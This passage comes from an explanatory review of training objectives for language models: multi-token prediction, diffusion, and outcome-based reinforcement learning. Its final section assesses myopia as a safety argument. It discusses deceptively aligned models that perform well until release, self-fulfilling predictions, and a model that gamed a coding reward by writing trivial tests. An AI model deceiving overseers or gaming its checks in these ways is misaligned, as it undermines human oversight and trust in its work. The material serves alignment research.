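All three methods that predict tokens improved planning but lowered the general score, even though their models trained on 12 to 21 percent more text than the next-token model. The drops from parallel heads are close to the variation between runs (about 0.7 points). The drop from DeepSeek's design is much larger, but its results varied widely, and Czinczoll and colleagues used their own implementation. Their result may reflect unstable training more than a flaw in the design. The poor Countdown score for future summaries has a similar explanation,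 since accuracy collapsed late in training in two of the three runs.

LightMTP kept nearly all of the general performance. Czinczoll and colleagues also checked whether its better Countdown score came from planning. After each equation a model wrote, they tested whether the remaining numbers could still reach the target. Models trained with LightMTP, parallel heads or sequential modules all kept more problems solvable than models trained on next-token prediction did, from the first equation onwards. This is good evidence of less short-sighted behaviour, because a first equation can be arithmetically correct and still make the target unreachable.

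Models trained to predict later tokens as well as the next one made fewer coding errors, such as undefined names and broken syntax. After fine-tuning on a set of Python problems, LightMTP's version with four separate targets solved 23.3 percent within ten attempts, compared with 15.2 percent for the next-token model. On school mathematics, its advantage was no larger than the variation between runs.

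*KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean–English language model, describes another test at this scale. Its developers tried DeepSeek's design on a 1.33-billion-parameter model before choosing the architecture of their 10.8-billion-parameter model. They don't list multi-token prediction among the larger model's components.

Reported gains also depend on how strong the next-token baseline is. Three of these studies trained models on Countdown. Their best multi-token models solved between 57 and 65 percent of problems, while their next-token models solved between 33 and 60 percent. The puzzles and architectures differed, but a large reported gain may partly reflect a weak next-token model. A developer comparing the two methods should tune both equally carefully.

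### Where the extra loss goes

Zhou and colleagues think that DeepSeek's design gains little from predicting further ahead because each added loss mainly improves its own extra module, which isn't used to choose the next token. Their method, ECHO, makes every additional prediction with the main network's own last layer, so the extra losses directly change parameters that the model uses to generate text.

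The comparison used a model with 10 billion parameters, about a billion of which are active for any one token. With one extra token, the average over 14 benchmarks was 35.2 for DeepSeek's design and 35.7 for ECHO. With three, the averages were 35.4 and 36.4. Another version of ECHO picks the number of extra tokens at random in each training step, usually one and occasionally two or three. It scored 36.3 with half the additional training overhead.

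The differences are small but seem real. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the training of both one-token versions, ECHO led by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, and doubling the training data barely changed the original lead. A version that sampled up to seven extra tokens scored lower than one-token ECHO before supervised fine-tuning (35.6) but higher after it (38.4 against 37.9), so choosing the horizon from scores taken right after pretraining would have led to the worse choice for a chat model.

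Next-token loss did not show which model was better. It differed by at most 0.006 across five of the models, and DeepSeek's design with three extra tokens had the lowest, although ECHO with three scored about a point higher on the benchmarks. Mean loss is also barely affected by other long-range abilities.

Every model in this comparison was trained to predict at least one token beyond the next. The experiment therefore shows that the design matters, but not that any of them would beat a model trained to predict only the next token.

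### Filling in text in another order

Text-diffusion models abandon the left-to-right order. The most common kind trains on real texts in which a random share of the tokens is hidden, and learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden and fills in a few at a time, easiest first. This suits problems that are simpler to solve backwards, as Trainin and colleagues found with path-star graphs.

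Diffusion models still have a mismatch between training and generation. In training, the visible tokens come from a correct text, but in generation the model wrote them itself. An early mistake can therefore affect everything the model fills in later, unless the decoding procedure lets it change tokens it has already written. The pattern of gaps also differs, because training hides tokens at random, while the gaps in generation are the positions the model has put off filling. When a model fills several positions in one step, it predicts each of them separately, so it can write "an rabbit", just as parallel heads can.

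### Comparing the methods

The choice depends mainly on how far ahead the useful information is and whether the model must also do well on general text.

| Method | What it changes | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | Each position also predicts later tokens, without seeing those in between | 100 percent on short star graphs; 3-SAT from 10 to 87 percent | Fails on longer star graphs; lowers general scores in small models |
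| Sequential modules (DeepSeek-V3) | Extra layers predict later tokens one after another | Countdown from 46 to 55 percent | Large general loss at 1.5 billion parameters; little gain from more modules |
| Shared last layer (Zhou and colleagues) | The main network's last layer makes the extra predictions | About one point above sequential modules with three extra tokens | No comparison with next-token training alone |
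| Future summary (Mahajan and colleagues) | One head predicts a summary of the remaining text | Science questions from 72 to 77 percent at 8 billion parameters | Roughly doubles training computation; unstable on Countdown |
| Next-latent prediction | The current vector and next token must predict the next vector | Nearly all path-star graphs solved; generation up to 3.3 times as fast | Small gains on general benchmarks; slightly worse next-token loss |
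| Hierarchical latent prediction (Shi and colleagues) | Adds a coarser vector, predicted several tokens ahead | HumanEval from 8.8 to 11.3 percent | Barely better than next-latent prediction |
| LightMTP (Czinczoll and colleagues) | The current vector predicts middle-layer vectors up to several tokens ahead | Countdown from 46 to 56 percent with almost no general loss | No clear gain in school mathematics |
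| Latent lookahead | The model runs extra internal steps before some tokens | Better results on mazes and Sudoku | Slower generation |
| Text diffusion | The model fills in hidden tokens in varying order | Learns path-star graphs from far fewer examples | Must still continue from its own mistakes |

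## Rewarding whole outputs instead of single tokens

In reinforcement learning, the model builds on the text it has written itself instead of a reference text, and it learns to raise the score of the whole answer instead of matching the next reference token. A program scores only the finished answer, so the value of an early token depends on what it leads to. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an answer scores 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't.

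### One score for every token

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q* the model's probabilities. Training tries to raise the average score of the model's own answers. The gradient of that average, called the policy gradient, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[A(y)\sum_{t}\nabla\ln Q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where the advantage *A*(*y*) is the answer's score minus the average score. Without *A*(*y*), the sum would be ordinary next-token training on a text the model wrote itself. The advantage makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more probable and those of worse answers less probable. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe the method as guess-and-check.

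Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" four times and gets it right once, so the average score is 0.25.

| Sampled answer | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 92 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 20 × 6 = 120, 3 × 6 = 18, 120 − 18 = 112 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 17 × 6 = 96 | 0 | −0.25 |

The update makes "20 × 6 = 120" less probable, although that step is correct, because the answer went wrong later. The steps that the top two answers share get 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in total, so they become more probable. The update separates these two answers only at the final number, where it makes 102 more probable and 92 less probable. A single group of answers is a noisy guide to which steps were good, but over many groups, the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more probable.

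GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Here the correct answer gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. GRPO then averages the training objective over the tokens of each answer and limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

Ranzato and colleagues' MIXER already used this kind of update in 2015, but it rewarded overlap with a reference text. Rewarding a correct final answer instead lets the model reach it through any sequence of steps.

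A reward alone does not make lookahead easy. If a model has to name the first node of a path-star graph immediately, the reward carries no more information than the correct node would, and GPT-2 large could not learn the task from the correct node. Letting the model write something before it answers helps much more.

### Writing the later steps first

In the small path-star graph with start 7 and goal 8, the answer is 7 5 1 8, and the hard token, 5, comes before the nodes that would help to find it. A model can reverse this order with a chain of thought such as "8, 1, 5, so 7 5 1 8". It is still trained to predict one token at a time, but no token now needs more than one lookup. This is why models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path backward from the goal could solve graphs of depth 20.

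Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. Their result has two halves:

- If the training texts contain the intermediate results, a simple recurrent network trained with teacher forcing can reach any desired accuracy. The number of updates it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
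- For some of the same tasks, if the texts contain only inputs and final answers, no polynomial-time learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

The positive half assumes a very wide network and a task that breaks down into a polynomial number of simple steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier results. The negative half relies on standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

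Wies and colleagues also bound the compounding error in this setting. When the network continues from its own steps, the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates under teacher forcing.

Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even linear next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable dataset of worked steps. Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, and it did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned for arithmetic.

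These results all assume that somebody has written the steps down. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives cases in which learning becomes hard even with written steps, because the steps come from sources that reason in different ways.

### When worked steps are rare

Much published text gives a result without the work behind it. Tsilivis and colleagues studied training on data in which worked steps are rare. Each training text begins with *d* random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the task is to give their product, known as the parity. A fraction *p* of the texts are long demonstrations, which give the running product after each bit, and the rest give only the final product. For the bits −1, +1, −1, −1, a long demonstration continues with −1, −1, +1, −1 and a short one with just −1.

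Long demonstrations are easy to learn from because each token is the previous token multiplied by a single bit. A short demonstration requires the model to combine all *d* bits in one prediction, and a model that combines only some of them does no better than chance.

With 50 bits and *p* = 0.25, small transformers trained on almost 13 million texts were right only half the time when they always output the most probable token. When they sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, they were right 62.5 percent of the time. The models had learned the long method and used it correctly in a quarter of their sampled answers, the same share as in the data, and guessed in the rest.

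Always picking the most probable token hides this ability completely:

1. The first output token equals the first bit in every long text and, by chance, in half the short ones. That is 62.5 percent of texts, so the model writes the first bit.
2. Of the texts that begin this way, 60 percent are short. The most probable next token is therefore the end marker.
3. The model stops after one token, which is the right answer half the time.

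The model continues at the second step only if *p* is above 1/3, and accuracy in the experiments jumped at about that value.

Reinforcement learning solves the problem by changing how often the model writes long answers. The simplest version that Tsilivis and colleagues used, called STaR, samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. All the long answers survive this filter, but only half the short ones do. After one round, the share of long answers is

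$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long answer each round. If 25 percent of answers are long, the share rises to 40 percent after one round, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1 percent, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold.

In the experiments, STaR and two policy-gradient methods took the transformers from guessing to perfect accuracy with very little extra training, while the answers grew from one token to 50. However, STaR was unstable at high sampling temperatures when the reward checked only the final token. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a similar result for a series of linear predictors, using STaR with a reward that checks the whole chain. The training needed grows polynomially with *d*, provided the share of long demonstrations isn't exponentially small.

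Reinforcement learning worked only after next-token prediction had taught the models to work step by step. In one experiment, three models trained on seven-digit multiplication, with worked steps in 10 percent of the texts. None of them learned the steps in pretraining, so reinforcement learning had no correct step-by-step answers to reward and failed.

The results were less clear when Tsilivis and colleagues tested a real language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics, with written reasoning in only 5 percent of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly made it as accurate as a model fine-tuned on examples that all had reasoning, and then more accurate. By the end, its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers think the model was drawing on its original pretraining.

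### New abilities or better use of old ones

In the parity task, the model learned the method through next-token prediction but began to use it only after reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of models that reason about mathematics and code, or whether reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems they could not solve before.

Much of the evidence uses pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters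 solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

A base model could do well at high *k* by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a stricter score, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every *k*.

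An overall score can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so overall pass@256 fell.

#### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured which tokens account for the improvement. They gave 120 competition problems to a base model with 4 billion parameters and a copy trained with reinforcement learning. At each position they compared the two models' most probable tokens. They used the trained model's token where the two differed and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

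| Who picks the tokens | Solved at the first attempt, percent |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Base model, with the trained model choosing where they differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model chose about 4 percent of the tokens in the mixed answers, but the mixture recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. The mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone.

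This supports the view that the base model could already do most of the steps. But the choices it lacked may be the ones planning requires. Each borrowed token changed everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. A reward for the finished answer depends heavily on such tokens, unlike the mean next-token loss.

#### Procedures absent from pretraining

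The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment with fully known training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. Most test problems needed more single steps than would fit within that limit.

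On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, even though it had trained only on easier levels. It had learned to combine steps, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every rewrite against the rules, so they know that most of these shortcuts were valid and that the shortcuts had never appeared in pretraining.

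Training only on the model's own successful answers, as STaR does, improved results faster at first but then levelled off. The model learns to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. In both cases, the model could already do the single steps and learned to combine them.

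#### How far the two views conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making small existing skills more reliable. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98 percent, the model succeeds 55 percent of the time. This improvement could be called either a new ability or a sharpening of existing skills.

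The rest may depend on which problems the model trains on. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that training on a mixture of problems mostly improves performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems extends what a model can solve, but doing so for too long makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In mathematics, where base models are already strong, this forgetting can cancel out the gains. On unfamiliar tasks there is less to forget, so overall performance improves.

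Studies of the models' internal vectors also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that probes for reasoning mistakes worked about equally well throughout reinforcement learning of a 1-billion-parameter model. But the model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly active by the end.

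There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it can already take into new procedures. The evidence is much weaker for abilities that don't build on such steps, because the model has to produce a correct answer by chance before a reward can reinforce it.

### The price of a single score

The trained model Zhang and colleagues studied wrote about 6,500 tokens per competition problem. Teacher forcing would provide a target for each token, while reinforcement learning provides one score for the whole answer. Even that score is often useless when the model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.04 percent of groups of four answers contain a success. In the other groups, all four answers fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

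Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when one final score can teach the right steps. In their simplified model, what matters is the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{the model takes this step})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{it takes another step})}$$

On average, training makes the step more probable if *ρ* is above 1 and less probable if *ρ* is below 1. If every correct step clearly improves the chance of success regardless of the other steps, the number of updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length.

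But if the model has to find out by trial which of *d* bits count towards a parity, a right decision about one bit helps only if all the other decisions are right too. When the model starts by choosing at random, *ρ* exceeds 1 by 1/2^(*d*−1), or about 2 in a million billion for 50 bits. Tsilivis and colleagues' models avoided this search because they had already learned the steps from demonstrations.

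A weak base model can also get stuck on a poor method. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The answer "1 1" is always correct, while "2 2" is correct only after the prompt 1. Suppose the model writes 1 as its second digit with probability *q*, whichever digit it wrote first. It then succeeds with probability *q* if it starts with 1 and (1 − *q*)/2 if it starts with 2. When *q* is below 1/3, starting with 2 succeeds more often, so training pushes the model towards "2 2" and it ends up right only half the time.

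Easier problems can provide the missing signal. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model has to follow one of two chains to its end. They proved that a one-layer transformer rewarded only for the final answer learns to walk along the chain, provided that enough training examples start near the end and the model begins with a slight bias towards moving forward. If all the examples start far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

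They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve systems of equations. On problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9 percent accuracy when trained only on that difficulty, and 96.2 percent when trained on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15. Even a mixture that stopped at difficulty 10 gave 91.6 percent. This further supports Frydenlund's explanation of the path-star task, that easier versions supply the intermediate steps.

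In a version where the equations formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions first traced the chain back from the unknown and then calculated forwards. Nobody had shown the model this method for the task.

Finally, rewarding whole outputs requires a way to score them. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that current reward methods work well in mathematics and code but struggle in open-ended domains. For example, no program can check whether a betrayal in chapter 3 of a novel prepares for a revelation in chapter 20.

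### What stays short-sighted

Reinforcement learning helps with much of what goes wrong in long outputs. Qwen3 models trained this way to reason no longer made more mistakes after seeing their own errors, and agents trained with it can now complete tasks that take a person about a week. But it mostly leads models to write their plans down, and may not make them better at planning internally. Xu and colleagues avoided it in their path-star experiments because a model that can write intermediate steps doesn't have to look ahead without them. Probes have also found only limited foresight within chains of thought, so a developer who switches reasoning off to save time may make the model short-sighted again.

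The written plan may not be sound either. In the multiplication example, "10 × 6 = 50, 7 × 6 = 52, 50 + 52 = 102" contains two errors that cancel out. It still scores 1, and the update makes all its tokens more probable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding final answers does not ensure that a reader can check the reasoning or that the answer depends on it. Models can also learn the intended strategy on their training task but fall back on a brittle one in unfamiliar domains, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes.

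The reward also has a limited horizon, because it can't depend on anything that happens after the program scores the answer. If a coding agent's reward depends only on whether the tests pass today, training doesn't reward it for writing code that another programmer can extend next year.

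## Judging whether one-step training makes a model safe

A reward that ignores next year is a drawback for a coding agent, but some AI alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) have hoped for systems that care only about their present output, because such a system has no reason to deceive anyone now for a later gain. The incentives in next-token pretraining are roughly this short-sighted by default, but they don't determine what aims a model ends up with, and later training can change them.

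### The argument from myopia

The main worry is deceptive alignment. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* defines a deceptively aligned model as one that does well in training because it is actively trying to look aligned for instrumental reasons. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, suggests that this could arise because a model might learn that training will modify it if it scores poorly. A model with other aims could then score well until its developers release it.

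Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, suggested myopia as a way to prevent this. The argument has four steps:

1. A deceptive model gives something up now, by doing what its developers want instead of what it wants.
2. It does this to gain something later, after training.
3. A model with myopic aims considers only how best to answer the present question.
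4. It therefore has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* says that myopia doesn't turn bad aims into good ones. In its example, an agent with bad aims earns 1 point if it defects during training and 4 if it waits until after release. The researchers want the agent to defect immediately, so that developers can see the problem and fix it. evhub also thought myopia wasn't enough by itself, because the task must be safe for a model to do well and developers need some other way to catch models that have learned the wrong task.

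Abram Demski objected in a comment that a short horizon may not be short enough to make a system safe. A system that optimizes only for the next second would still use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it.

Even an agent with myopic aims might act as if it cared about the future. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button earns an agent 1 point now but loses it 10 points in the next episode. A myopic agent should press unless it expects its earlier self to have reasoned the same way. In that case, if it presses, its earlier self probably did too, which would leave it with −9 points now. Refraining leaves it with 0, so it refrains, as a far-sighted agent would.

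The LCDT post proposes an agent that assumes its actions can't affect any other agent's decisions, or its own later ones. This assumption rules out deception in the post's examples, but it also stops the agent from asking a person to open a door, because the agent doesn't expect the request to make a difference. The protection against deception fails if the agent models a person as a mechanism rather than as an agent.

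### What pretraining rewards

These proposals describe agents that someone would have to build. By janus's analysis, ordinary pretraining already has one of the three kinds of myopia.

Pretraining rewards looking ahead when that helps predict the current token, as it does in chess. It also optimises the predictions in a text together. If a text poses a hard sum and gives the answer a few easy words later, the model can learn to work on the sum while it predicts those words, even if it perhaps predicts them slightly less well.

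Pretraining doesn't account for the consequences of predictions, because no prediction can change the training text. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it chooses its predictions without considering their effects.

We can calculate how strongly this discourages a model from overusing "slept" to make the next word easier to predict. Suppose real texts continue "The dog" with "barked" 80 percent of the time and "slept" 20 percent of the time. "Slept" is always followed by "soundly", while ten words are equally likely after "barked". One model gives the true probabilities, and another gives "slept" too high a probability. The last column is calculated as if the next word followed the model's own verb instead of the one in the training text.

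| Probability given to "slept" | Loss on the verb | Loss on the next word, real text | Loss on the next word, model's own verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | 0.50 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | 1.84 | 0.23 |

With teacher forcing, assigning too much probability to "slept" raises the total loss by 1.36 nats. If the next word instead followed the verb the model generated, the same distortion would lower the total loss by 0.25 nats.

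A myopic objective doesn't guarantee a myopic model. Rubi and Johannes point out that the training data contain no case where a prediction affects its own outcome, so a model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can have the same loss. In a comment, one of them said that myopia is more likely than not by default, but that no gradient pushes towards it and nobody can currently guarantee it or test for it.

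*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to expect that pretrained models won't be deceptive. First, prediction is a very simple goal for a model that has already learned how the world works, so a hidden goal would be hardly any simpler to learn. Second, a deceptive model needs a goal that concerns the future, an extra step that pretraining doesn't directly reward. Both arguments about what training tends to find are plausible, but experiments on large models haven't confirmed either.

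### Predictions that influence what they predict

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcome. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model trained on old market data predicts that a stock will fall. The model's users sell, and the stock falls. A prediction that is accurate once people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

There may be several fixed points. Rubi and Johannes imagine an event whose true chance would become 80 percent if a model predicted 80 percent, and 30 percent if it predicted 30 percent. Both predictions would be accurate, but their average losses would be 0.50 and 0.61 nats. A model that minimised its expected loss would therefore choose 80 percent, even if its objective covered only that one prediction. Hubinger and colleagues worry that models would push the world towards predictable states, which may not be good for people.

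A model that just reports its estimates has no such preference. Rubi and Johannes think training may well favour this kind of model, because calculating which report would score best takes extra work and doesn't improve the score on historical data. Training can also ignore a prediction's effect on the world when computing the update, an approach Treutlein and Hudson study in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that such methods don't optimise the choice between fixed points, which depends instead on where training starts and how it proceeds. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but training could still lead to a harmful fixed point.

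Another approach is to have the model predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Developers could hide a random few of its predictions until the outcomes are known and train only on those. But if two companies each had such a model, each model's predictions would still account for people reading the other's, and the two models could still converge on a self-fulfilling prediction.

### Training on text that models wrote

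Language models write a growing share of the text on the internet, so a new model may train on the output of its predecessors or even its own. Hubinger and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on its own output makes it more likely to imitate AI systems and produce self-fulfilling predictions.

Training a model on model-written text doesn't necessarily give it an incentive to influence that text. Once written, the text is as fixed as human text. Even in on-policy distillation, the usual per-token loss treats the student's text as fixed. The incentive appears when the loss for a token also includes the losses for later tokens, as it did when Strauss and colleagues' student learned to refuse benign requests.

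Selecting among models can create the same incentive even if no training update takes the consequences of predictions into account. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a simple task in which a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. The best prediction for each is zero, but if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A myopic learner should ignore this opportunity.

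Models trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then trained many models in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the population was large, the models often learned to give up accuracy now to make their later tasks easier.

In a second test, an agent could cooperate by giving up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. The agent tended to repeat its actions, so the algorithm wrongly credited its current cooperation with the reward from cooperating earlier.

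Moving the models between separate copies of the environment largely fixed both problems, because a model no longer benefited from its own earlier sacrifice. The same method didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation.

The models were tiny, so we can't infer from these results how often this happens in language models. But the results show that a training process as a whole can be non-myopic even when its loss is myopic. A developer who keeps whichever chatbot version retains the most users over a month is also selecting for long-term effects.

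### Imitating people who plan

Most human text comes from people with long-term aims, and a good predictor has to reproduce their behaviour. Even a consequence-blind model may write out a plan to gradually win the victim's trust when asked to continue a fraudster's emails.

janus's answer is that the scheme serves the simulated character and not the model. This matters because the model would write an honest accountant's emails just as readily. But the distinction doesn't protect the victim if a program actually sends the emails. Consequence-blindness constrains why a model produces an output, not what the output does.

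*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) presents imitation as part of the solution, because a myopic system could do far-sighted work by imitating a far-sighted process that people believe to be safe. Critics replied that this moves the difficulty to the imitated process, which has to be both safe and capable enough to be useful.

Hubinger and colleagues see another risk. To predict people who plan, a model needs internal machinery for planning. During pretraining, the model uses this machinery only for prediction, but later training could repurpose it to pursue the model's own goals.

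### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

Under reinforcement learning, the training objective is no longer consequence-blind, because the reward for an early token depends on what the model writes afterwards. If a misleading first step raises the final score, training reinforces it.

Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback is still a predictor, and that the training only selects which kind of text it predicts, such as the replies of a helpful assistant. The training could instead produce an agent that pursues reward. They suggest mixing in more pretraining, or penalising the model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities, to make the first outcome more likely.

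Rewarding a model over a limited horizon doesn't limit the horizon of its aims either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how networks could learn to plan towards internal goals that generalise to broad scopes.

The best reply is that reinforcement learning can be made myopic too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its present step. That reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later:

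$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r_{\text{immediate}}+r_{\text{approval}}$$

The overseer supplies the foresight, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off at a later step.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward depended partly on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote much better code.

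A step in MONA can be an entire response, so MONA doesn't make a model short-sighted from token to token. It can't prevent tricks that work within one step, such as flattering a user. The overseer must judge each step without seeing its outcome, and in the experiments the multi-step tricks could return when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee what the model will do, and that it may prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

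### Blocking gradients between positions

Another proposal is to enforce myopia inside the transformer by blocking gradients between positions, as in the myopic training that Wu and colleagues tested. This might make the model's computation easier to interpret, but it lowers accuracy, and in janus's informal experiments the drop was larger in larger models.

Blocking credit from passing through the attention layers would guarantee very little about a model's aims. In pretraining, a model already has no incentive to change the text that follows, with or without the block. In reinforcement learning, the block leaves the dangerous incentive in place, because a misleading early step still gets credit for a high final score, and that credit doesn't have to pass through the attention layers. A model could also work out a long-term plan at a single position, or write the plan down and read it back.

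### Questions to ask about a safety claim

When someone says that a model is safe because it only predicts the next token, the following questions help to establish what the claim means and how good the evidence is:

1. **Which sense of myopia does the claim rely on?** Next-token prediction is myopic in supervision by definition, but the argument about deception needs myopia in aims.
2. **Which training stage does it describe?** Consequence-blindness is a property of training on fixed text. If the released model also went through reinforcement learning, ask what the reward depended on and how much later it came.
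3. **Did developers select models by their long-term results?** If so, the selection could reward influence even if each update didn't.
4. **What happens to the output?** A forecast that investors follow or a plan that a program carries out can do harm even if the model has no aims.
5. **What test supports the claim?** A low loss or a failure to plan rhymes says nothing about aims. A better test gives the model a chance to sacrifice present accuracy for a later benefit.

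For example, a tester could ask a model for two forecasts and tell it that skewing the first will make the second easier. In a control condition, the tester says there will be no second forecast. If the model skews the first forecast more often when told there will be a second, it is acting on later consequences. If it doesn't, it may be myopic, but it may also have missed the opportunity or recognised the test, which a deceptive model would have a reason to pass.
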